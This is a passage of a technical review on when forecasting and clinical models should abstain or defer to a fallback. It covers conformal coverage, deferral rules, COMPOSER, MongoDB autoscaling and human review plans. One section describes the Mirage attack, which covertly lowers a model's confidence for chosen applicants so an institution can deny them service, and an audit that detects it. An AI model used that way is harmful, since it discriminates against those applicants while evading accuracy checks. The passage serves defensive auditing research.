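Fang's method kept the average within 5% in every run. When the average covered all forecasts, the method's intervals were only 2–3% wider than ACI's after the first phase. Most of the widening came early, when 16% of the first 4,000 forecasts had infinite intervals. That is 640 forecasts, or nearly two years of daily forecasting.

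Short fixed windows require far more infinite intervals. A window of 500 forecasts with a 5% target allows 25 misses. To estimate the true total within the window, the method subtracts one running total from another, and the uncertainty in both grows with the time since monitoring began. Once that uncertainty exceeds 25 misses, the method can guarantee staying within the allowance only by issuing no more than 25 finite intervals in every 500. Fang therefore recommends windows that grow with the record, and says that a fixed window gives a useful guarantee only over a limited monitoring period.

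This is a problem for the company because a long record hides a recent failure. Although ACI has no guarantee for short windows, its highest average miss rate over 500 forecasts was 7.5% in the median run, compared with 27.9% for split conformal intervals. Most companies would probably accept a miss rate of 7.5% instead of 5% if the alternative was an infinite interval 96% of the time.

### Coverage without information

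The main objection to this approach is that a predictor can meet a coverage target without using any information about the outcome. For example, a predictor could issue nine infinite intervals and one empty interval in every ten forecasts. Its coverage would be exactly 90% under any shift, but its intervals would be useless for scheduling power stations. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) includes a similar example with a very large finite margin. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a random version that issues an infinite interval with probability 90% and an empty one otherwise. That version even has the right coverage on hot days, unlike the company's real model.

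ACI uses the data, but its long-run bound doesn't distinguish it from this trivial predictor, and the proof of the bound depends on infinite intervals. ACI can also issue an empty interval if its level reaches 1, although with a step size of 0.01 the company would first need 900 hits in a row. Empty intervals become more common when coverage is controlled more strictly. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) shows that a strict limit on long-run coverage can force even perfectly calibrated intervals away from their ideal form. When another hit would take coverage too far above the target, its method issues an empty set to force a miss.

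The trivial predictor does badly on other scores. One is the pinball loss, which for a 90% interval adds 0.9 for every megawatt by which the error exceeds the margin and 0.1 for every megawatt by which the margin exceeds the error. Very wide margins therefore produce a large loss, and the company can compare its total with what the best fixed margin would have produced. Liang and colleagues instead measure how far the true probability of a hit is from 90% on each day and add up the gaps. An infinite interval is 10 points off and an empty one is 90 points off, so the trivial predictor has an average gap of 18 points even though its average coverage is exactly 90%.

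### When a wide interval should trigger a handover

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) notes that a large prediction set may mean either that the model is truly uncertain or that the conformal method suits the data badly. The infinite intervals in the ten-day example came from the method, which had run out of past errors even though a margin of about 800 MW would have been enough. The company should check whether the method is causing the wide intervals before it attributes them to the model.

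Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose the reserve power station must run when demand exceeds 16,000 MW. If the forecast is 15,000 MW with a margin of 710 MW, the station can stay off, because the upper end of the interval is 15,710 MW. With a margin of 1,100 MW, the interval runs from 13,900 to 16,100 MW, and the company cannot tell from it whether to start the station. The company then has to decide some other way, so the model has in effect abstained. On a mild day with a forecast of 12,000 MW, the same margin would not affect the decision.

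One such day is a reason to use the fallback for that day. For a full handover, the company could watch ACI's level, which is in effect a count of excess misses. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, the level reaches zero when the model has had ten more misses than the target allows. Handing over at that point would be much like following the rule for banks, except that a long run of hits offsets later misses.

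However, the level is a bad guide to when the model should return. In the ten-day example, finite intervals came back on day 9 because infinite intervals can't miss, even though the model hadn't improved. The company needs to keep scoring finite intervals in the background, because those can miss.

*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) builds such a test into its method. The method forecasts for one unit, such as a share in Tokyo, using the errors already known for similar units, such as US shares that traded earlier. When ACI would issue an infinite interval, the method uses the largest of those errors as the margin. Applied to the company's own errors, this rule would have set the margin at 710 MW on days 4 to 8, and the 850 MW error on day 6 would have counted as a miss. The method's guarantee is weaker and holds only if the available errors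 are large enough to support the target and the missing outcomes are missing at random.

Another option is to count abstentions separately from coverage. The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) either issues a prediction set or abstains and requests the true answer. It is designed to control both its coverage and how often it abstains, while keeping the sets small. The company could then no longer meet its coverage target by quietly issuing more infinite intervals.

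### Resetting intervals when block coverage fails

DriftOCP, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, keeps the margin fixed until the record shows that it is wrong. It divides time into rounds of 3, 9, 27 forecasts and so on, and sets the margin for each round from the errors in the previous one. After each outcome, it takes every block of days in the current round that ends today and calculates

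|hits − 0.9 × days| ÷ √days.

If the result for any block exceeds a threshold, the method discards its old errors and starts again with a round of three forecasts. It tries every starting day because an earlier run of unusually good coverage could otherwise hide a recent run of misses.

Liang and colleagues tested DriftOCP on simulated series of 10,000 forecasts with sudden jumps in noise, a steadily growing bias, gradually growing noise or no change. The best step size for ACI differed between series. DriftOCP did about as well as ACI with the best step size for each series, a step size nobody could have known in advance.

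The threshold in these tests was 4, which is very high for a company with one forecast a day. Even an unbroken run of misses takes 20 days to exceed it. If the factories raise the miss rate to 37%, a reset would typically take about 220 days, unless a new round begins first and updates the margin. A lower threshold would trigger resets sooner, but it would also make a reset during a heatwave more likely, since the method's theory assumes independent data.

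The intervals are also unreliable just after a reset. The largest of three errors gives a margin that contains the next outcome 75% of the time, and the company would use it for nine forecasts. The second largest of those nine errors gives a margin that contains the next outcome 80% of the time, and the company would have to use it for the next 27. This period lasts less than two days with hourly forecasts but more than five weeks with daily ones, and the fallback might be the better choice during those weeks.

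### Abstaining to call for retraining

ACI can widen an interval without limit. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) instead set a maximum width in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, and their method issues no interval if even the widest one fails a test. They intend the lack of an interval as a sign that the model needs retraining.

Their method is for models that work in two stages. The electricity company's model might first forecast the temperature and then turn it into a demand forecast. Once the day is over, the company can rerun the second stage with the actual temperature. If the original error was 500 MW and the error with the actual temperature is 150 MW, the second stage accounts for 150 MW and the first for the remaining 350 MW. The margin combines typical errors from both stages:

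margin = a × (high quantile of first-stage errors) + b × (high quantile of second-stage errors).

The weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. The method tries many pairs of weights on recent forecasts and keeps those for which it can reject the hypothesis that the miss rate is above the target. With 100 recent forecasts, a 10% target and a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a bad pair, a single pair passes only if it has at most five misses. Correcting for testing many pairs lowers this limit further. Allowing a tolerance of 5 percentage points raises the limit for a single pair to about ten misses.

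If no pair passes, the method abstains. The company can choose lower quantiles for one stage to make the method abstain sooner when that stage goes wrong. The split can also help the company decide what to retrain. The new factories would increase the second-stage errors without making the temperature forecasts worse, so the company could retrain only the second stage.

Zhang, Amin and Perakis tested an adaptive version on US used-car prices. The first stage forecast supply-chain indicators six months ahead, and the second turned them into prices. In 2020 the pandemic disrupted car production, and prices began a steep and lasting rise. The method's 80% intervals kept up with the change better than ACI's, but they were also 21% wider on average (19.0 against 15.7), so the extra width may explain part of the improvement. Conformal PID control, which extends ACI by also reacting to accumulated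 and anticipated errors, is a more informative comparison because its intervals were almost as wide, at 18.5, and it still covered the change less well. When a shift affected both stages together, the two-stage method had little advantage over the others.

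## Comparing the model with its fallback, and what abstention costs

A company that watches only its model's misses, alarms and interval widths can hand over to a fallback that does even worse. Days that are hard for the model are often hard for any method. On the fourth view, the company should therefore hand over only if the fallback would do better on those same days.

Suppose forecast errors cost the electricity company an average of £10,000 a day in calm weather and £30,000 in storms, and 10% of days are stormy. In thousands of pounds, the average loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12. If the model abstains in storms, the average loss on the forecasts it releases falls to 10, but the total depends on the fallback:

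| Policy | Average loss on released forecasts | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release every forecast | 12 | 12 |
| Abstain in storms, fallback loses 40 | 10 | 13 |
| Abstain in storms, fallback loses 20 | 10 | 11 |

Selective risk is 10 in both of the last two rows, so the company can't use it to judge whether abstaining has helped.

### The total loss

With a release rate r and a selective risk R, the average total loss is

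L = r × R + (1 − r) × (F + c),

where F is the fallback's average loss on the withheld forecasts and c is the cost of calling on the fallback, such as an engineer's time. If the model would have lost M on average on the withheld forecasts, abstaining changes the total by

(1 − r) × (F + c − M).

If the fallback loses 20 in storms, the change is 0.1 × (20 + c − 30), so abstaining saves money when c is below 10, or £10,000 per stormy day.

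F covers only the withheld days. A fallback that loses 14 in calm weather and 20 in storms averages 14.6 over the year. The model averages 12, but the company still gains by using the fallback in storms.

A full handover also has a one-off cost, for instance for changing schedules and later changing them back. If that cost is K and the handover lasts n days, it pays only if

n × (model's average loss − fallback's average loss) > K.

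Suppose the new factories raise the model's loss to 18 a day, the fallback loses 15 a day and K is 60. The handover saves 3 a day, so it must last more than 20 days to save more than K. A two-week handover would save only 42, so it would raise the total loss even though the fallback was better throughout.

### The optimal deferral rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best way to choose between two models case by case. They study cascades, in which a small, cheap model handles easy cases and passes the rest to a larger, slower one. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities that the first and second models are right about a particular case, and c for the cost of using the second. Keeping the case with the first model has an expected loss of 1 − p₁, and passing it on has an expected loss of 1 − p₂ + c. The best rule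 is therefore to pass it on when

p₂ − p₁ > c.

The electricity company can apply the same rule to forecasts by abstaining when the model's expected loss exceeds the fallback's by more than c. Chow's rule is the special case in which the fallback is always right.

Many cascades use only the first model's confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this works just as well if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ rank cases in the same order. They do, for example, when the second model is equally likely to be right in every case.

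The company's fallback doesn't meet this condition. Last week's demand is a poor forecast in the first week of a heatwave, because it comes from a cooler week, but a good one in the second week. These invented figures, in MW, include the model's own estimate of its error, which it learned before the factories opened:

| Kind of day | Model's own estimate | Model's average error | Fallback's average error | Better choice |
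|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 | 200 | 300 | Model |
| Hot, first week of a heatwave | 450 | 450 | 700 | Model |
| Hot, second week of a heatwave | 450 | 450 | 250 | Fallback |
| Mild, a month after the factories open | 200 | 410 | 300 | Fallback |

If the company abstains whenever the model's own estimate is above 300 MW, it makes the wrong choice in the second and fourth rows. In the fourth, last week's demand already includes the factories, so the fallback has adapted without retraining. Simple rules can beat sophisticated models when conditions change, as they did with many COVID-19 case forecasts.

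Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which referring cases based on the first model's confidence alone should fail. In one, the first model recognised all kinds of images and the second specialised in dogs. The rule often sent the specialist pictures of other things, which it was likely to get wrong. Considering the specialist's confidence as well gave clearly higher accuracy for the same number of referrals. When the second model had trained on every kind of image, adding its confidence made little difference.

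In another test, they gave random labels to the training images in up to 25 of 100 classes. Neither model could learn those classes, so referring these images to the larger model wasted computing time. In the last test, some classes had only a tenth as many training images as others but were equally common after training. The larger model did better on the rare classes, and a rule that had learned this outperformed one based on confidence alone.

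To learn such a rule, Jitkrittum and colleagues score each past case as +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. A small network then learns to predict the score from the first model's output. But in one version of the dog test, the network fitted its training cases well and did poorly on new ones. When the second model's mistakes are hard to predict, it may be safer to rely on the first model's confidence alone.

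The electricity company can record the errors of both its model and its fallback every day, whichever forecast it used, because looking up last week's demand takes almost no effort. In a cascade, running the larger model on every case would defeat the purpose. If the company's fallback were an engineer, it would need to pay for some extra forecasts on randomly chosen days.

The shortage of storms is harder to overcome. Suppose the daily difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 30. A year has about 36 stormy days, so the average difference has a standard error of 5 if the days are independent. A true advantage of 10 for the fallback would be barely distinguishable from chance. A company that insists on such evidence may use the worse method in storms for a year. A rule based on misses avoids that wait because it needs no data on the fallback, but it may trigger a handover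 that increases the loss.

### Choosing among several experts

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) extends the choice to a group of experts with different strengths. The method uses conformal prediction to give each case a set of plausible labels. If the set has one label, the system accepts the model's answer. If it has several, the system refers the case to the expert who has been best at telling those labels apart.

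Suppose the model can't distinguish between melanoma and a harmless mole for a particular skin lesion. The method looks up each doctor's past cases in which the correct diagnosis and the doctor's diagnosis were each one of these two. If Dr A was right in 14 of 20 such cases and Dr B in 18 of 20, the case goes to Dr B, even if Dr A is more accurate across all kinds of lesions. This score leaves out melanomas that Dr B mistook for a third condition, so it may overstate how well Dr B will do.

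On a collection of skin images, the combined system was more accurate than either the model or the best single expert:

| Model | Model alone | Best expert | Combined system | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 80.6% | 89.6% | 39% |
| VGG-11 | 81.7% | 80.6% | 90.0% | 37% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.9% | 80.6% | 90.8% | 32% |

Comparing only overall accuracy would have ruled out every expert as a fallback. The gain came from sending each expert the cases that suited them, which supports comparing the model with its fallback case by case. However, the nine experts were simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%. The method may suit real doctors less well, because it assumes that an expert is equally good at all lesions of the same kind.

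The method also refers every ambiguous case, even if no expert is likely to do better than the model. Bary and colleagues compare the model with the fallback only indirectly, by choosing the conformal miss rate that gives the whole system the highest accuracy on a separate set of cases. They tested the method only on classification, so a version for demand forecasts would need a different way to score experts.

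### A sepsis model that returns "indeterminate"

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a hospital model that predicts sepsis and is designed to abstain on unfamiliar patients. Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the organs and can be fatal. COMPOSER compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data fit neither group closely enough, because of a recording error, missing tests or an unusual condition, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk score.

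They trained and tested it on records of 515,720 patients from two US healthcare systems. Out of more than 6 million predictions, it abstained on about 20% for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. The rates were higher in intensive care:

| Unit | Abstention rate without sepsis | Abstention rate with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

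COMPOSER rarely abstained from every prediction that could have caught a patient's sepsis. In the median test group, this happened for 1.1% of patients with sepsis.

COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care at a hospital whose data it had not trained on, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is less than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency department, false alarms fell by 78%.

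Shashikumar and colleagues credit these reductions to abstention, but COMPOSER also processes its inputs differently from the simpler network, which may account for some of the improvement. In intensive care, the share of alarms that were correct hardly changed (24.3% compared with 23.0%). That is hard to reconcile with an 85% fall in false alarms at the same sensitivity, unless the two measures count alarms differently.

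When COMPOSER declines to score a patient, it labels the patient indeterminate, and the fallback is ordinary care. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat such a patient differently from one with a low score. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that a patient with many missing values might get more laboratory tests. They compare COMPOSER with other models, which doesn't show how well staff do on the patients it declines to score.

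*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego, where nurses began receiving COMPOSER's alerts in December 2022. Over the next five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period predicted 11.4% without the alerts, a difference of about 22 deaths. In the same five months, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended treatments, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

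The estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points relies heavily on that prediction. Actual mortality before the alerts was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the statistical model's estimate that mortality would have risen without the alerts. The study wasn't randomised, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites.

It also tested the whole alert system, including staff training, so it can't show how much abstention contributed. Fewer false alarms may have helped nurses take the alerts seriously. Each nurse received only 1.65 alerts per month, and nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately in more than half of cases. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study, welcomes the result because few medical AI models have progressed beyond tests on old records.

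More recently, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a fallback for patients whose COMPOSER scores fall in an uncertain range. These cases go to a language model that considers 19 possible conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. A hospital could measure the fallback's accuracy on exactly the cases it receives.

### Database forecasts that only add capacity

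Forecasts of demand for computing can use a cheaper fallback. MongoDB (2026) describes an experiment with its database hosting service, which moves customers to larger or smaller servers as their workload changes. The existing reactive system changed the server size only after a period of overload or underuse. The experiment added a long-term forecaster, which learned daily and weekly cycles from several weeks of data and predicted the next few hours.

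These forecasts were useful only for workloads with regular cycles. The average errors were:

| Quantity | Workloads with cycles | Workloads without cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3% | 50% |
| Queries | 19% | 71% |
| Database objects scanned | 27% | 186% |

The prototype therefore ignored the long-term forecaster whenever its recent error was large, a mechanism that MongoDB calls "self-censoring". The fallback was a short-term forecaster that extended the trend of the last hour or two. It was more accurate 68% of the time than the simpler rule of repeating the latest value, and it reduced the error by 29%.

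MongoDB had tested its fallback against a simple alternative, but the trigger depended only on the long-term forecaster's error. Under the deferral rule, the prototype would compare both forecasters' recent errors. A 19% error from the long-term forecaster would be a reason to switch if the short-term forecaster's error was 10%, but not if it was 30%.

The prototype also had to estimate how much processor use a forecast workload would cause on each size of server. These estimates were too inaccurate for 13% of customers' databases, so MongoDB excluded those databases from predictive scaling altogether.

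MongoDB replayed past data for 10,000 databases and estimated that the prototype would have saved an average of 9 cents an hour per database, or millions of dollars a year across the whole service. Average overload would have fallen from 3.8% to 0.4%. These figures compare the whole prototype with the reactive system, so they don't show how much the self-censoring helped.

The production version uses different algorithms. According to MongoDB (2025), it began reaching customers in November 2025, and forecasts can trigger moves only to larger servers. The reactive system still decides when to move to smaller ones. According to MongoDB's current documentation, the reactive system also takes over when a spike isn't cyclical or predictable.

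MongoDB's only stated reason for using forecasts in one direction is that the first version is "conservative". The costs of the two possible mistakes may explain the choice more fully. A needless move to larger servers costs money until the reactive system reverses it a few hours later. On one price list, moving up one size from a mid-range server cost an extra 96 cents an hour, so four unnecessary hours would cost about $4.

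Mistakenly moving to smaller servers could slow down a customer's application at its busiest time. Moving back up takes several minutes, and severe overload can interfere with the move. An older version of MongoDB's *Cluster Auto-Scaling* warns that automatic moves to smaller servers may leave customers unable to handle their workload. Davis and Humeau, who developed the project, say in a talk summary that a mistake by the algorithm "can be very costly".

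The electricity company could also abstain in only one direction, letting the model's forecast start the reserve power station but requiring an engineer's agreement before turning it off. That would save some of the engineer's time while guarding against the more expensive error.

### Staff time

When the fallback is a person, their average loss F can rise as the model abstains more. Suppose an engineer who can handle two forecasts a week receives seven during a stormy week, and their average loss rises from 20 to 35 because they have less time for each one. Abstaining is then worse than using the model, whose loss is 30. Bary and colleagues also stress that experts' workload needs managing to avoid mistakes from fatigue.

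A system that refers fewer cases may still need more staff time to set up. With the ResNet-18 model on the skin images, a competing method reached 89.2% accuracy while referring 15% of cases, and the method of Bary and colleagues reached 89.6% while referring 39%. They say the competing method gave its model extra training, which raised the model's own accuracy by roughly 4 to 5 points and reduced the need for referrals.

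The competing method also needed each of the nine experts to label 8,000 images instead of 840, which is 64,440 more labels in total. It made 24 fewer referrals per 100 cases. If a label takes as long as a referral, the competing method saves staff time only after about 270,000 cases.

A model also wastes staff time when it abstains on cases it could have handled. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases, some of which lacked enough information for a diagnosis. Even with explicit permission to abstain, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that lacked information. One model, Mistral-3.1-24B, did this less often but also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases that did have enough. Models that made fewer unsafe diagnoses tended to abstain more often without need, so a higher abstention rate did not mean they had found the right cases to refer.

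### Why an abstention rate cannot qualify a deployment

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose approving an AI system only together with a plan for human review. They tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and answers below a threshold would go to a clinician. The reliability of the combined system is

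(release rate × accuracy on released answers) + (review rate × reviewers' accuracy).

This is the total-loss formula for right and wrong answers, with the cost of review kept separate. Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to find the lowest review rate that met a target and the other half to test the chosen threshold. A system qualified only if a 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability reached the target, here 76%. Four of the results were:

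| System | Accuracy without review | Review rate | Qualifies at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | Yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | Yes |

GLM-5.2 fails, although it looks best on both accuracy and review rate. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was only about 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers couldn't have made it qualify, because they would have seen only 10.9% of the cases, and it needed a review rate of 32%.

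Gemini-3.1-Pro qualifies only because clinicians review every case. Its stated confidence took only five distinct values, and when Chatrath and colleagues chose a threshold, none short of full review met the target. A rule that approved systems for low abstention rates would favour GLM-5.2, and one that rewarded caution, Gemini-3.1-Pro.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 would need about 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases, probably because its confidence was less informative. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 68% for Claude Sonnet 5, with ties counting half. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right from wrong answers.

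A threshold that only just meets the target on past cases often fails on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore required an extra 5 percentage points of estimated reliability when choosing each threshold. With this margin, 95% of the review plans they tried met their targets on the second half of the cases, compared with 46% without it.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption by Chatrath and colleagues that reviewers are 90% accurate. If reviewers were 80% accurate, the estimated reliability would fall by 3.9 points with GPT-5.4 and by 3.0 points with Claude Sonnet 5. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' accuracy may depend on the threshold, since the referred cases can be harder than average. They propose reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each plan still qualifies, so that a hospital could check whether its own clinicians reach that level.

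### How people decide after a model abstains

Measuring how accurate clinicians are when they work alone may not be enough, because an abstention can affect their judgement. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

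The clinicians judged the first three patients without AI. For the other six, a random half of them saw all of a model's predictions, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some predictions. The main analysis covered the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction, and the model was wrong on nearly all of these.

Clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time when working alone, but 50% of the time when they saw the model's wrong predictions. Abstention, which withheld those predictions, restored part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then left more conditions untreated than when they worked alone, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for this illness.

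One possible explanation is that clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. If so, clear instructions weren't enough to prevent it. After assessing the three patients without AI, the clinicians who would see only some of the predictions had to confirm that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative, and that they should make their own assessment.

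The experiment favoured abstention because the system used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real model would hide more correct predictions and show some wrong ones. Participants also always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference between those cases and the later ones. Neither would affect the comparison between the two randomised groups.

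For the electricity company, the engineer's ordinary record could therefore be a misleading value for F. A better measure would come from days when the engineer knew the model had abstained.

### Unequal abstention across groups

A policy that lowers the average loss can still make some people worse off. Suppose 80% of the company's customers live in a city and 20% on an island, where the model has fewer past records. The model abstains on 10% of days for the city and 40% for the island, and its average loss on those days would have been 30 in both places. The fallback's average loss on those days is 15 in the city and 40 on the island. Over all days, abstaining lowers the city's average loss by 1.5 and raises the island's by 4. Weighted by customers, the company's average loss still falls by 0.4.

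Similarly, among patients without sepsis, COMPOSER abstained on about a quarter of predictions in intensive care but about 15% in the emergency department. Patients with missing data may also be more likely to get an indeterminate result, so any group that receives fewer tests could lose more of its early warnings. A hospital would need to compare abstention rates by age, sex and ethnic group to find out whether this happens.

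Abstention rates need not be equal across groups. Shashikumar and colleagues designed COMPOSER so that they could control its abstention rates separately for patients with and without sepsis. A lower rate is desirable for those with sepsis, because they could die if a warning is missed. Unequal abstention also does less harm when the fallback is what everyone had before. The MongoDB customers without regular cycles still have reactive scaling, so they miss an improvement but are no worse off. The island's customers in the example, however, are worse off because the company replaced a better forecast with a worse one.

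The company could prevent this by calculating the total loss for each group separately and abstaining only in groups where doing so lowers that loss. This is difficult for small groups, because the company may have too few records to measure F.

### Abstention as a way to deny service

An institution could also use abstention to avoid people it doesn't want as customers. A lender could make its model appear uncertain about them, then send their applications to a slow manual review or reject them. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues show in *Confidential Guardian* that this is technically possible. Their attack, Mirage, lowers a model's confidence for chosen kinds of applicants while keeping its predictions accurate, so an outsider who tested only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

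They also propose an audit that compares confidence with accuracy on a reference set of cases. Suppose the model states 60% confidence for 200 applicants but is right about 190 of them, or 95%. Its low confidence is then suspicious. The lender might give the auditor different confidence values from those it uses in practice. To prevent this, the audit uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets the lender prove the values came from the deployed model without revealing how the model works.

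Rabanser and colleagues report that the audit effectively prevents this misuse, though it presumably requires enough of the targeted applicants in the reference set. The audit would pass a model that really is uncertain about a group because the lender collected too little data on it, even though those applicants would face the same delays or refusals.

The Basel Committee's rule for banks deals with a similar temptation more bluntly, by counting a missing risk figure as an exception.

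## Which signals show that a forecaster is failing

The electricity company can compare its model with the fallback on stormy days only if its records separate those days from the rest. An overall average can hide them completely. Suppose the model's 90% intervals contain demand on 95% of calm days but only 45% of stormy ones, and one day in ten is stormy. Interval coverage is then

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%,

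which is exactly on target. Over 1,000 days, the model misses on 45 of the 900 calm days and 55 of the 100 stormy ones, so a tenth of the days produce more than half the misses. Kupiec's statistic depends only on the total and is zero for this record. Christoffersen's test would pick up the clustering if storms lasted several days, but not if they came one day at a time.

The average can also stay the same while the model gets worse in storms. If coverage used to be 92% on calm days and 72% on stormy ones, the average was 90% then too. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example in which a doctor's intervals could have 95% coverage overall but be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients was high enough.

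### Coverage that holds while errors grow

Coverage is even less informative when the intervals adapt. After the new factories open, an adaptive method widens its intervals until coverage returns to 90%, even though the model's average error on a mild day has risen from 200 to 410 MW.

With adaptive intervals, the company therefore has to watch their width. If it uses a fixed margin, the width never changes, so it has to watch coverage, which falls to about 63%. A company that issues adaptive intervals can get both signals by also tracking the coverage of a fixed margin in the background.

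Neither signal identifies the cause. Adaptive intervals widen after the factories open, but also during a heatwave or after an unlucky week.

### Width and recent error as warnings

A wide interval might still be a useful warning about a single forecast. Inácio and colleagues compared interval width with other signals, including their own metamodel, a second model that predicts before each forecast how badly the forecaster will do.

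To train the metamodel, they run the forecaster over past data and record its error at each date. They then convert each error into a percentile within its own series, which is the number of smaller errors divided by one more than the total number of errors. Seventeen of the company's 19 calibration errors are smaller than 520 MW, so a 520 MW error has a percentile of 17/20, or 0.85. The metamodel, built from decision trees, learns to predict these percentiles from features of the last twelve months or eight quarters, such as trend and seasonality. Percentiles have no units, so one metamodel can learn from many series.

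The data were three collections often used to compare forecasting methods, M3, M1 and Tourism, with 3,797 monthly and quarterly series in total. Two neural networks, NHITS and KAN, forecast six months or four quarters ahead. Inácio and colleagues trained the metamodel on M3 and applied it to M1, or trained it on M1 and applied it to Tourism. For the results below, they first adjusted it using earlier forecasts from the new collection. The table gives the average percentage error of NHITS on the monthly tourism series, for the forecasts it released:

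| Share withheld | By interval width | By variability of recent errors | By metamodel | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| 5% | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.295 | 0.275 |
| 20% | 0.322 | 0.277 | 0.264 | 0.226 |
| 40% | 0.343 | 0.249 | 0.226 | 0.182 |

Using interval width to choose which 40% of forecasts to withhold raised the error by 12%, so the company would have done better to abstain at random. Ranking forecasts by the variability of recent errors, a signal similar to MongoDB's recent-error rule, achieved 46% of the improvement a perfect ranking would give, and the metamodel achieved 65%.

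But the width in this test was crude. Inácio and colleagues calculated it from the errors of a few recent forecasts, so it did not reflect anything unusual about the next one. A second width, based on the variance of recent errors, did about as badly. Part of the problem may be that a series with large numbers tends to have wide intervals even if its percentage errors are small, so a rule based on width would withhold its forecasts first. Widths that a network learns from the inputs can do much better, as they did on the leaf outlines in the tests by Stradiotti and colleagues. The tourism result is therefore evidence against a shortcut for calculating widths, and only weak evidence against using width at all.

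The metamodel was not always the best signal. On the quarterly M1 series with NHITS, withholding 10% of forecasts based on the variability of recent errors left an error of 0.087, compared with 0.098 for the metamodel. The metamodel had the lower error at 40% withheld, but its advantage on these series across all the shares tested was not statistically significant.

Percentiles only rank errors within a series, which is a more serious limitation for the company. Like a score based on old variances, the metamodel would probably keep selecting the same days after the factories opened, and most of the forecasts it released would be far too low. The metamodel can help the company choose which forecasts to withhold, but not decide whether to withdraw the model.

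### Missing data and changed context

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) offers an explanation for why a signal can work well in one setting and fail in another. Structural uncertainty comes from missing data, as in a region the company has only just begun to supply. Contextual uncertainty comes from changed circumstances, as with the factories, and can be large even where records are plentiful. The number of past observations is a good guide to structural uncertainty but not to contextual uncertainty.

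The theorem in the title gives the condition under which stricter abstention never lowers accuracy. Wherever the company sets the threshold, the cases in any band just below it must be no more accurate, on average, than those above it. Doku admits that this is little more than a requirement that confidence reflect accuracy, but it is easy to check on past data.

Doku tested the idea on 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens website. A model predicted users' ratings, and a count of past ratings decided which predictions to withhold first. In two tests the users or the films were new, so data were missing. In the third, the model had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, and tastes may have changed. The last column uses a different signal for that third test, the disagreement between five copies of the model trained from different random starting points. The figures are root-mean-square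 errors, in rating points:

| Share withheld | New users, by count | New films, by count | Later ratings, by count | Later ratings, by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.067 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.063 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

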